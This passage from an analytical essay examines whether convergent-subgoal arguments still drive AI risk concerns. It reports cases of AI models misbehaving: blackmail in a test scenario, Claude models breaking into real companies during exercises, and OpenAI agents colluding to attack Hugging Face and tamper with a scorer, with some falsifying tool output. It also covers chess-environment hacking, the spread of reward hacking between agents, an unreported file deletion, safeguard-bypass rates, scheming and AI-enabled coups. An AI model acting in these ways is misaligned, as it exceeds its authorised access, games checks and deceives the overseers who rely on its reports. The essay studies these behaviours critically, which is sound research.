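Play-acting doesn't explain everything, however. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real, but in only 7% of those where it said it was in a test. This is a correlation, because the model's own statements determined which group each run fell into, and whatever made it take the scenario seriously may also have made it act more drastically. But if it had misbehaved only because it recognized the fiction and played along, it should have used blackmail more often when it said it was in a test.

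The study's main weakness is that its scenario was contrived. The affair and the replacement both come up in a small set of emails, and the researchers deliberately left the model few milder options. They reported no known cases of such behaviour in real use. The experiment therefore shows what many 2025 models could do in a situation designed to lead to such behaviour, but gives little idea of how often a similar situation would arise.

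Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, argued in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that research of this kind was repeating the mistakes of attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Several researchers had reported that chimpanzees were producing sentences in sign language, but sceptics reviewed the recordings and found that the animals were often copying their trainers. Summerfield and colleagues saw similar faults in studies of scheming, including reliance on striking anecdotes, too few control conditions, weak theory, and descriptions that credit models with human motives.

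Their criticism is hard to answer for a single model that tried to copy itself while making money. It is weaker against *Agentic Misalignment*, which included control conditions, and against Palisade's tests, which varied the instructions. Even there, a high rate of blackmail shows only what a model did, and Summerfield's group was right that connecting the behavior to a motive takes further argument.

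### Break-ins during Anthropic's tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents that year in which Claude models had entered outside organisations' computer systems, though nobody had set out to provoke this behaviour. All four happened during exercises in which the model had to retrieve secret data from a fictional target. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity.

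| Model | What it did | What Anthropic found on rerunning parts of the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software on a public repository and entered a security company's database | Hints that its surroundings were real hardly changed its actions, but a plain statement stopped the original plan every time |
| An internal research model | Attacked neighbouring systems after its own target went offline, then stopped when it recognised a real company | It stopped within ten steps in only 5.5% of reruns |
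| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target | It attacked much less often after clues that nobody had authorised the attack |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in the same depth |

Parts of the Mythos 5 episode look like resource acquisition. The model needed an email account to publish the software, and a phone number to get the account. It searched for cryptocurrency only to pay for the number, then found a free way to get the account. Anthropic reports no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight.

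Anthropic blames the incident on recklessness, a willingness to keep trying to solve the task even when this could do harm, and on biased reasoning, in which the model explained away evidence that its targets were real. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs one at a time, the copies classed 79% of them as likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such signs at only about 1% of its steps.

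Anthropic restarted the internal research model from around the point where its target went offline and told it that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model gave up within four turns every time. So it had attacked neighbouring computers because it had a task and no way to quit, rather than as an end in itself. This fits the convergence thesis and recklessness equally well.

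The effect of reminders supports recklessness as the explanation. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, the model stopped in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the latest thing it had read, but in only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found it in all three incidents it studied in depth. A consequentialist agent that had weighed the rule against its goal would have no reason to change its mind after three more turns of its own work. Hägele and colleagues found that errors become less consistent over longer tasks, which also suggests something less orderly than a plan.

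Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the same model, Mythos 5, took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, as it normally did at the time, so a faulty connection can't be the whole explanation.

Newer models did better, though not well. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to say what they would have done on the real internet. Anthropic was also assessing its own products, but it has given METR, a nonprofit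 that evaluates AI models, wide access for an independent investigation.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Recklessness alone is a less satisfying explanation of the July 2026 incident at OpenAI. The company was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, when agents escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, then examined the agents' motives in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

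In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) describes about 1,200 agents, each meant to work alone, that used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within hours they had found a way to produce the right answer to any ExploitGym task, but they judged that the automatic scorer might reject answers obtained by cheating. Their most common reason for the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. Others attacked to get solutions, credentials or infrastructure to share.

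OpenAI attributes the behaviour to impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time, and messages from other agents. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved were 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task. Participation also tended to rise with the amount of reasoning the agents could do. This is roughly what one would expect if the agents were using the message board as a means to a good score when they couldn't get one in the ordinary way.

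The agents also sought things that would help with almost any task on a computer: internet access, credentials, shared tools, and influence over how the scorer judged them. Since they were all trying to pass the same kind of test, this doesn't show that agents with very different final goals converge. OpenAI's account of earlier training runs comes closer to showing this, because the agents' tasks had almost nothing in common except that more access would help with each of them. In May, an agent completing a spreadsheet tried to reach the internet for files it couldn't open, and another left a message asking other agents for a protein file. A third agent, whose task was to give a social media post a particular time, obtained administrator rights on its machine.

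That is better evidence for the pursuit claim than any benchmark provides, but it is also evidence of a trained habit. OpenAI found that agents in training had earned reward after probing systems they were not supposed to touch, and that such probing became more common over one of the runs that produced the main model. The two explanations are compatible here, because reward strengthened the habit specifically when extra access had helped.

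This may explain the contrast with OLMo-3. Administrator rights don't help a model earn reward for a correct proof, but they often help one that works on a computer with faulty tools. The studies measured text in one case and actions in the other, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that the OLMo-3 result would apply to models trained to complete long tasks with real tools.

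Self-preservation explains the agents' behaviour much less well. Some agents ended their own runs so that others could learn how the scorer reacted. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes an agent that was asked to accept "permadeath" and a peer that argued its sacrifice could "save hundreds". Bostrom made an exception for software that can copy itself, so these sacrifices don't refute him, but they are odd behaviour for agents that cared only about their own scores. OpenAI's explanation is that its models, which it had trained to collaborate through an official tool, carried the habit over to the message board.

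The agents often recognised that they were breaking the rules. Axios quotes one that noted in its reasoning that the attack was out of scope, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it." Investigators found only a handful that considered alerting OpenAI, and none that did. More than 7% of the transcripts contained tool output that an agent had deliberately falsified, in what Greenblatt calls easy-to-notice tests. But the agents seldom seemed to want to deceive people. Their target was the automatic scorer, which fits Højmark and colleagues' finding that o3 came to side with its grader. The agents wrote out their intentions in plain language, so this was not a treacherous turn.

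Commentators disagreed about whether this was what the old argument had predicted. Oli Buckley, a cybersecurity professor, had said that the models hadn't developed an agenda of their own. In *Going rogue*, Häggström agreed about the facts but pointed out that the paperclip maximiser doesn't develop its own agenda either. The philosopher Maarten Boudry objected to this kind of reasoning, saying that the agent behind the attack didn't care about its own existence apart from its task and that nothing suggested it had resisted shutdown. Häggström and Boudry both wrote before METR and Redwood published their findings.

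Boudry's first point is what the convergence thesis predicts, since under that thesis survival matters only as a means. His second is a better objection, because an agent that could foresee a shutdown and needed to keep running to finish its task should have tried to prevent it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking a year since the book of that name, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) count the summer's events as support for their view, citing agents that acquired resources and investigated "their own mortality". The description of agents acquiring resources is fair, but the experiments with ending runs that Greenblatt describes were meant to reveal how the scorer worked, and agents volunteered for them.

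Häggström is right that the attack has the structure of the classic argument, in which a harmless goal leads to harmful means. The attack is also evidence against Drexler's hope that bounded tasks would prevent convergent subgoals, since every agent had a limited assignment and could stop once it had a passing answer. But the agents' aims were less ambitious than the disempowerment claim requires. OpenAI also reports that the tendency to compromise infrastructure during these tests can fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. A subgoal that depends so heavily on the agent's setting is quite different from the persistent drive Omohundro described, though the reduction would be little comfort if agents mostly worked in settings like the test.

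### What weaker models reveal about stronger ones

On 20 October 2026, METR published an outside review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that their best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing.

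Carlsmith's incentive condition explains why good behaviour by an AI with limited capability is weak evidence about its goals. An AI that expects to fail if it seeks power has reason to do its job whether or not its goals are safe.

The better a dangerous model is at hiding, the weaker a passed test is as evidence of safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a model would take control if it could, and that a harmless model always passes its tests. If a dangerous model hides well enough to pass 98% of the time, a pass lowers the 10% only to 9.8%. If it hides poorly and passes half the time, a pass lowers the figure to about 5%.

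Adamczewski and Garfinkel had hoped for such clumsiness because it would let developers discover faults while they were still small. The incidents of 2026 partly support this hope. The agents at OpenAI discussed their cheating openly, and investigators could read what they had written. But as models get better at concealing their aims, a clean record becomes less informative, and a developer may not notice when that happens. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

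Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. Any judgement based on what models couldn't do in July 2026 therefore needs rechecking with each new generation. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether more powerful systems would try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on the tests. Anthropic ran into this problem with Mythos 5, when its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment as severe as the incident revealed.

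## Which other dangers gained attention, and do they depend on convergent subgoals?

The attack on Hugging Face began as an attempt to cheat on a test. Researchers now divide their attention between the older argument about convergent subgoals and several other dangers, including cheating. Some of these dangers don't depend on that argument, while others are part of it under a newer name. We can tell them apart by asking what could still go wrong if developers could remove any tendency in AI systems to seek survival, resources or influence as a means to other ends.

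### Reward hacking

Training can reward only what can be checked. Suppose a model working on a hard programming task tries equally often to solve it honestly and to write code that passes the automatic tests without solving the task. If the honest attempts pass 5% of the time and the cheating attempts pass 50% of the time, training reinforces cheating ten times as often as honest work. If the model improves until its honest attempts pass 90% of the time, training reinforces honest work more often, but it still reinforces cheating whenever the cheating passes.

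In a well-known test, Palisade Research asked models to beat Stockfish, a chess program far too strong for them. As Ward (2026) recounts in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, OpenAI's o3 hacked its environment in 88% of runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board, and never won a game fairly. The earlier o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of its 123 runs. One can object, as with Palisade's shutdown tests, that an instruction to win doesn't clearly prohibit hacking. Editing a board file isn't a convergent subgoal, because it helps only with winning that game.

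The UK AI Security Institute has found models cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* distinguishes two kinds of damage. A deployed model may cause harm by pursuing its task through unauthorised means. In an evaluation, a model may appear to have an ability when it has only exploited a flaw in the test.

On 1 December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of how often models cheat. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. The tracker also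 counts it as cheating when an agent tampers with the scorer or reaches a goal in a way that undermines the goal's purpose.

The table's figures come from the tracker and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the launch.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
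| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly eighty times the lowest, and Google's three models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. So capable models don't have to cheat, and developers can probably train much of it away. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, but a model may still behave well because it detects the test. Even at a rate of 0.8%, a model would cheat 8,000 times in a million such tasks.

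Agents can also pick up cheating from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When agents knew that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate cheat successfully, 94% cheated too. Even after an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. The habit carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing.

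In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. An agent that reasoned carefully about its score would have little reason to copy a method that a reviewer had just rejected, so the copying looks partly like imitation. Imitation may also help explain how the agents at OpenAI drew one another into the attack on Hugging Face.

Reward hacking does not depend on convergent subgoals, because it requires only a gap between a test and its purpose. But these subgoals can make it much worse. Fooling one test spoils one result, whereas the OpenAI agents went after credentials, internet access and the scoring system itself because these would help them cheat safely.

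### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues drew attention to emergent misalignment in 2025, when they trained models to write insecure code and found that the models became hostile on subjects unrelated to programming. According to the persona model, such training shifts a model towards the kind of character who would leave security holes in code, rather than only teaching it a narrow rule about code. This explanation doesn't account for why only some answers become misaligned.

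Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied how the training process, the original model and the data affect emergent misalignment. They first varied the learning schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. They then recorded the original model's internal activity as it read the test questions, before any harmful training. This activity could predict how well aligned the model's answers to particular questions would be after that training.

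Finally, Zhang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity before and after the narrow training. The changes on the training examples overlapped moderately or strongly with those on the unrelated test questions. This suggests that narrow training affects unrelated answers because the network uses some of the same internal processes for both kinds of question. It also gives developers something to measure before they train a model, although preventing a bad score is harder than predicting one.

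Ordinary reward hacking might set off the same process. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. If so, a developer who tolerates cheating on programming tests risks that misbehaviour as well as bad code. In one proposed remedy, inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that cheating is allowed in this case. Cheating is then less likely to teach the model that it is a character who breaks rules.

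None of this depends on convergent subgoals. The model's hostility isn't a means to a goal, and a model that doesn't try to preserve itself could still give a user dangerous advice.

### Power sought for its own sake

Bostrom's thesis predicts that an agent will seek power when power is useful to it. A model might also learn to seek power as a character trait or habit, and keep seeking it even when it isn't useful. In *Misguided power-seeking*, Taylor (2026) thinks this could become dangerous earlier than power-seeking calculated to serve a goal.

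Carlsmith's incentive condition shows why. The AI in the earlier example values control at 100 and its job at 30, so a 20% chance of taking control isn't enough to make it try. If it also values the attempt itself at 40, it will try even with no chance of success, because 40 is more than 30. Poor judgement can have the same effect. An AI that doesn't value the attempt will still try if it believes its chance is 40% when it is really 1%.

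Taylor expects such mistakes because models' abilities are uneven. A model may be excellent at hacking, where a computer can check each result, but poor at judging whether a particular break-in serves a larger plan. It could then skillfully carry out the dangerous first steps of a hopeless takeover, and those steps could do damage even if people defeated the plan. Taylor therefore recommends more work on option control, which means limiting what a model can do instead of relying on its motives or good sense.

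A model could acquire a desire for power directly from a persona, since human writing contains many ambitious characters. In one experiment, researchers trained an open coding model on 6,000 examples of a Machiavellian persona. The model began to seek power in other settings too, but showed relatively little of the broad hostility typical of emergent misalignment. A test for one of these faults could therefore miss the other. The experiment shows that developers can instil power-seeking deliberately, but it doesn't show that ordinary training does so.

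Reinforcement learning could also lead models to seek power. According to *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, rewarding outcomes strengthens the reasoning that achieves them well, and such reasoning tends to arrive at subgoals like gaining resources. The same process can also change a model's character. If power helps on thousands of training tasks, a model may come to value it for its own sake, just as someone who saved money to buy a house may keep hoarding money after buying it.

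Convergent subgoals play no part in the first route. In the second, power has to be useful during training but need not be useful when the model later acts. Telling such a model that it doesn't need the extra access wouldn't stop it, though it should stop an agent that wanted access only as a means to another goal.

The incidents of 2026 only partly match the scenarios Taylor uses to illustrate the danger. The Claude models that broke into real companies were skilled at hacking and misjudged their surroundings, but they were trying to finish an exercise and showed no sign of seeking power.

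### Where scheming belongs

Lists of current AI risks often include scheming as a separate item. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), for example, assesses hacking, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research, and self-replication. It covers scheming under strategic deception, where it also includes an experiment on emergent misalignment. Grouping the two makes sense for testing because both can produce a model that misleads people, but the usual explanation for scheming is quite different from the explanation for emergent misalignment.

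The argument that training tends to produce schemers assumes that almost any long-term goal gives a model reason to behave well until it has a better opportunity to pursue that goal. A schemer therefore pursues two of Bostrom's subgoals. It behaves well so that developers will keep using it (self-preservation) and won't change its goal (goal-content integrity).

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* contrasts scheming with reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model needs no further reason to do well in training, while a schemer must first reason that scoring well now will serve a distant goal. That extra step makes scheming a more complicated hypothesis, but it doesn't show that training avoids scheming, because a schemer that reasons well can score just as highly.

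Someone who no longer worries about convergent subgoals but still worries about schemers needs another explanation for scheming. A model might imitate a treacherous character from fiction, lie from habit, or value power for its own sake. In the last case, the goal doesn't come from convergence, but the good behaviour in training does, because the model has to be deployed before it can gain power. Most of the reason to expect scheming therefore depends on a tendency towards convergent subgoals.

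### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without any machine trying to take it. Christiano described such a decline in 2019, and Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, developed the idea for the economy, culture and the state. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
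2. People keep these systems in line partly by explicit choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so companies that escape public influence can use their wealth to change the law, for example.
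6. The losses may accumulate until people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps can't even secure what they need to live.

Companies grow coffee beans and open cafés without being ordered to, for example, because people spend part of their wages on coffee. But if AI systems do nearly all the work, most people will have no wages to spend, and companies can earn more by supplying other buyers. Similarly, a state that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has to take some notice of them, and it may take less if machines provide both.

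Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. If people's share of all spending fell from 100% to 10% while the economy grew twentyfold, they could buy twice as much as before, but nine-tenths of production would serve somebody or something else. This is relative disempowerment, and many people might welcome it. If their share then fell to 0.1% while the economy reached a hundred times its original size, they could buy only a tenth of what they could at the start, which is absolute disempowerment. By then they may have lost the political influence needed to reverse the change.

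One objection is that machines without goals of their own must be working for somebody. If AI systems reliably obey their owners, the owners keep their influence, and only the rest of humanity loses it. The main answer is that an owner who insists on understanding and approving every decision will lose business to competitors who don't, so even owners may end up with little real control. But the objection has some force, since it suggests that in many versions of this scenario power would pass to a small group of people before everyone lost it.

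*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises another assumption, that AI progress continues while the institutions around it decay. Advanced AI needs chip factories, power stations and investors, all of which rely on working institutions. A collapsing society might therefore stop building better AI before people had lost all influence, though the collapse would itself be harmful.

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks AI could go wrong in faster and more dramatic ways, but that gradual disempowerment would remain a problem even if humanity survived those. He knows of no good solution and thinks all the known options seem horrible, especially to anyone who rejects all collective methods of steering the future on principle.

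Gradual disempowerment could happen even if no AI system ever sought power. Companies and states would still be under pressure to gather resources, because they grow or disappear depending on how well they compete.

### People who seize power with AI

A would-be dictator has always needed help. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to keep the state running, and enough refusals can stop a coup. In 2025 Tom Davidson and others at the research organisation Forethought argued that AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of the people who might refuse. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* identifies three ways in which advanced AI would raise the risk:

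- Leaders could replace staff with an AI workforce that is loyal only to them.
- Someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that others would find hard to detect.
- A few people could gain exclusive access to AI that excels at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

Some researchers think that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies are the most likely to attempt a coup, and that one could succeed even in an established democracy.

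A more extreme outcome is that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, Stefan Torges (2026) puts the probability of this at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend. He attributes most of the risk to routes that involve a head of government. The two largest are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, which he puts at 2–10%, and a democratic leader who joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the head of a company are less likely, at about 8% in total, because a company must first get past its own government.

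As Torges acknowledges, these figures are mostly his intuitions, combined using a simple model. They also depend heavily on the assumption of a 70% chance that some country gains a decisive strategic advantage over the rest of the world. Nearly every route uses this figure in roughly the same way, so lowering it to 35% would cut the total by about half.

That assumption comes from Bostrom. Many researchers who moved away from *Superintelligence* after 2016 had doubted that any single system would gain such a lead. Torges assumes such a lead again, but with a person in control of the system. He notes that the abilities that would let a misaligned AI take over could let whoever controls an aligned one do the same. His 23% figure assumes that alignment is solved, so it doesn't depend on any subgoals that AI systems might develop by themselves.

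The motive to seek power comes from people here, so the danger would remain even if machines had no ambitions of their own. The claim that power is useful for many different goals also applies to people. Someone who wants to enrich a family, spread a religion or protect a country can do more toward that goal by controlling the state.

The two kinds of takeover could make each other easier. One commenter on Forethought's work pointed out that a plotter has to trust AI systems to seize power and can't easily use other people to supervise them, which would give a misaligned system an unusually good opportunity. Secret loyalties also make the two kinds harder to distinguish, because a system that hides its loyalty to a general behaves like a schemer even though a person chose its hidden goal.

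### Misuse, and Nielsen's objection to the word

Far less powerful people might also do great harm with AI. Nielsen imagines a member of a doomsday cult who asks a superintelligent system to design a deadly, fast-spreading virus. He thinks a well-aligned system's refusal would be an unstable protection, because some armies and open-source developers will want systems that don't refuse, and because others can remove the safeguards cheaply. The biologist Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues had spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an open model to make it far more helpful with dangerous biology.

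In Gray Swan's tracker, a single attempt to get round the safeguards against help with biological weapons succeeds 2.9% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% with Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, someone would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts with GPT-6.2 Astra. They probably aren't independent, since a developer may notice and ban a persistent user. An improper answer is also a long way from a working weapon, but a refusal that works 97% of the time is still a weak barrier against determined people.

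One such group was Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits that tried to bring about the end of the world in the 1990s. Its attacks killed dozens of people and affected thousands, but Nielsen cites a historian who says police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill more than four million. Nielsen fears that AI will give groups like this the competence they have lacked.

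The example draws on the vulnerable world hypothesis, which Bostrom proposed in 2019. In Nielsen's version, the question is whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a technology that could end humanity and is cheap and easy to make. If there is, machines that speed up science may find it, and the obedience of any particular machine will then matter little. On this view, a rogue superintelligence is only one example of a more general danger, the power that AI gives to whoever or whatever wields it.

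Nielsen stresses that he worries about rogue machines as well as misuse. He thinks people will probably build agents with their own interests, because such agents will be profitable and interesting to make. But he argues that treating loss of control as the basic issue misleads people who believe in the rogue-machine threat as well as sceptics, because the believers put their efforts into alignment. In his view, alignment speeds up the arrival of dangerous abilities by making AI easier to sell, without making the world better able to survive them.

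Nielsen's strongest opponents expect institutions to adapt as they usually have. Governments can restrict laboratory equipment and screen orders for genetic material, and they will have advanced AI to help them. Nielsen agrees that this should work in the short term but doubts that it can keep pace with sudden advances. The two sides disagree about whether a recipe for ruin exists and how quickly someone might find it, and neither can settle the question. Nielsen thinks the hypothesis is probably true, but reports that an acquaintance he greatly respects considers it extremely unlikely.

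His premises don't fully support his charge against alignment research. If rogue machines and dangerous technology are both real threats, solving alignment is not enough, but it may still be necessary. Whether the research does more harm than good depends on how much it accelerates AI, and he asserts that acceleration without measuring it. His central point doesn't depend on the charge, because a machine with no interest in survival or resources could still explain to someone how to make a terrible weapon.

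### How the dangers compare

| Danger | Mechanism | Dependence on convergent subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Training strengthens whatever passes the test | None for simple cheating; they can extend it to credentials, networks and the scorer |
| Emergent misalignment | Narrow training changes a model's wider character | None |
| Power sought for its own sake | A persona or a trained habit makes power attractive in itself | None if it comes from a persona; otherwise power must have been useful in training |
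| Scheming | A model behaves well so that it can pursue a hidden goal later | Strong, in the usual explanation |
| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions stop needing people and so stop serving them | None in the AI systems; companies and states compete for resources |
| Seizure of power by people | AI replaces the helpers who might have refused | None in the AI systems; the plotters supply the motive |
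| Misuse and dangerous technology | AI makes destructive knowledge easier to find and use | None |

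## How widespread is the shift, and who still holds the older view?

Scheming is the only one of the newer dangers that relies heavily on convergent subgoals, but this doesn't show that researchers have given up the older argument. Hardly anyone has asked them whether they have. The most useful survey dates from 2020 and covers whole scenarios rather than the premises behind them. Most respondents thought the catastrophe that Bostrom made famous was less likely than they once had, but they still took the danger of misaligned systems very seriously. Since then, some of the best-known AI scientists have moved towards the older argument.

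### What safety researchers thought in 2020

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, many of them at organisations such as MIRI, Bostrom's institute and Open Philanthropy. Seventy-five replied. The survey asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the cause. The last column of this table is not from the survey.

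| Scenario | What happens | Does it rely on convergent subgoals? |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | A single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world | Yes |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | Training accidentally produces many systems that seek influence | Yes |
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | Systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people permanently lose some influence | No |
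| War | Developments in AI make a war between humans catastrophic | No |
| Misuse | People deliberately use AI to cause the catastrophe | No |

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each scenario and 20% for "other scenarios". Individual answers varied widely. Every scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent, while 64% of respondents gave at least three scenarios no more than 10% each. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (complete certainty).

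The median respondent gave the first three scenarios, in which misaligned systems cause the harm, a total of 50%. Each of the five scenarios received an average of between 15% and 18%, so the two that rely on convergent subgoals together received about a third of the probability. In 2020, then, these researchers saw the older concern as one risk among several.

Clarke and colleagues also found that 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate of the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. This is the best available figure for how many people changed their minds, but it doesn't show that they came to doubt convergent subgoals. They may instead have stopped expecting the rapid rise to power that the scenario requires.

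Clarke and colleagues add that respondents may have come to think another catastrophe would happen first. Their estimates could also have fallen because they learned of more scenarios. For example, a researcher might once have put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10%, with 8 points of that from "Superintelligence". After hearing about war and misuse, she raises the total to 20% but keeps "Superintelligence" at 8 points because she finds it as plausible as before. Its share of the risk has still dropped from 80% to 40%.

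The survey has other weaknesses. Its definition of an AI catastrophe included a nuclear war that a well-aligned AI would have prevented, and one respondent remembered being unsure whether to count such cases. Clarke and colleagues later regretted naming one scenario after Bostrom's book, which describes many scenarios. Anyone who had rejected the arguments and left the field probably didn't receive the survey.

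### What other AI experts know about the argument

Most people who work on AI have never been part of that small field. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics and fewer than a tenth of them safety researchers. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of the term, which doesn't match the detailed results. Most of these experts can't have abandoned the argument, because they had never studied it under that name.

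Even so, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI. That statement is close to the pursuit claim, but someone might agree with it for another reason, such as that models imitate people.

Field's figures also suggest where safety researchers and other experts disagree. The survey used a scale from 1, strongly disagree, to 5, strongly agree.

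| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The groups differ only slightly on whether advanced AI will have such drives but greatly on whether people could stop it, which suggests that their main disagreement is over the disempowerment claim. But the safety researchers' averages on all nine survey statements are multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from only seven people.

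Field suggests that much scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research. Among respondents familiar with "instrumental convergence", 29% expected future AI to be a tool without goals, compared with 41% of the others. Those familiar with the term were also less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field also gave respondents short passages on AI risk, which hardly changed their opinions.

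About 10% of the people Field emailed responded, and those interested in the subject may have been more likely to. Larger surveys have asked how likely a catastrophe is, but not why it would happen. According to Field, roughly 40% of respondents to the AI Impacts survey of thousands of authors saw more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey emphasised extinction without specifying a mechanism. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it was still important to know whether most researchers considered existential risk a concern. That is a fair defence, but without a specified mechanism the survey can't measure support for this argument.

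An older comparison has the same limit. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a survey that Bostrom helped run between 2012 and 2014 found that people in the philosophy of AI and similar fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, while technical researchers put it at around 7%. No published survey from 2026 appears to have asked about convergent subgoals, so it is unclear how many people changed their minds because of that summer's break-ins.

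### How governments and companies list the dangers

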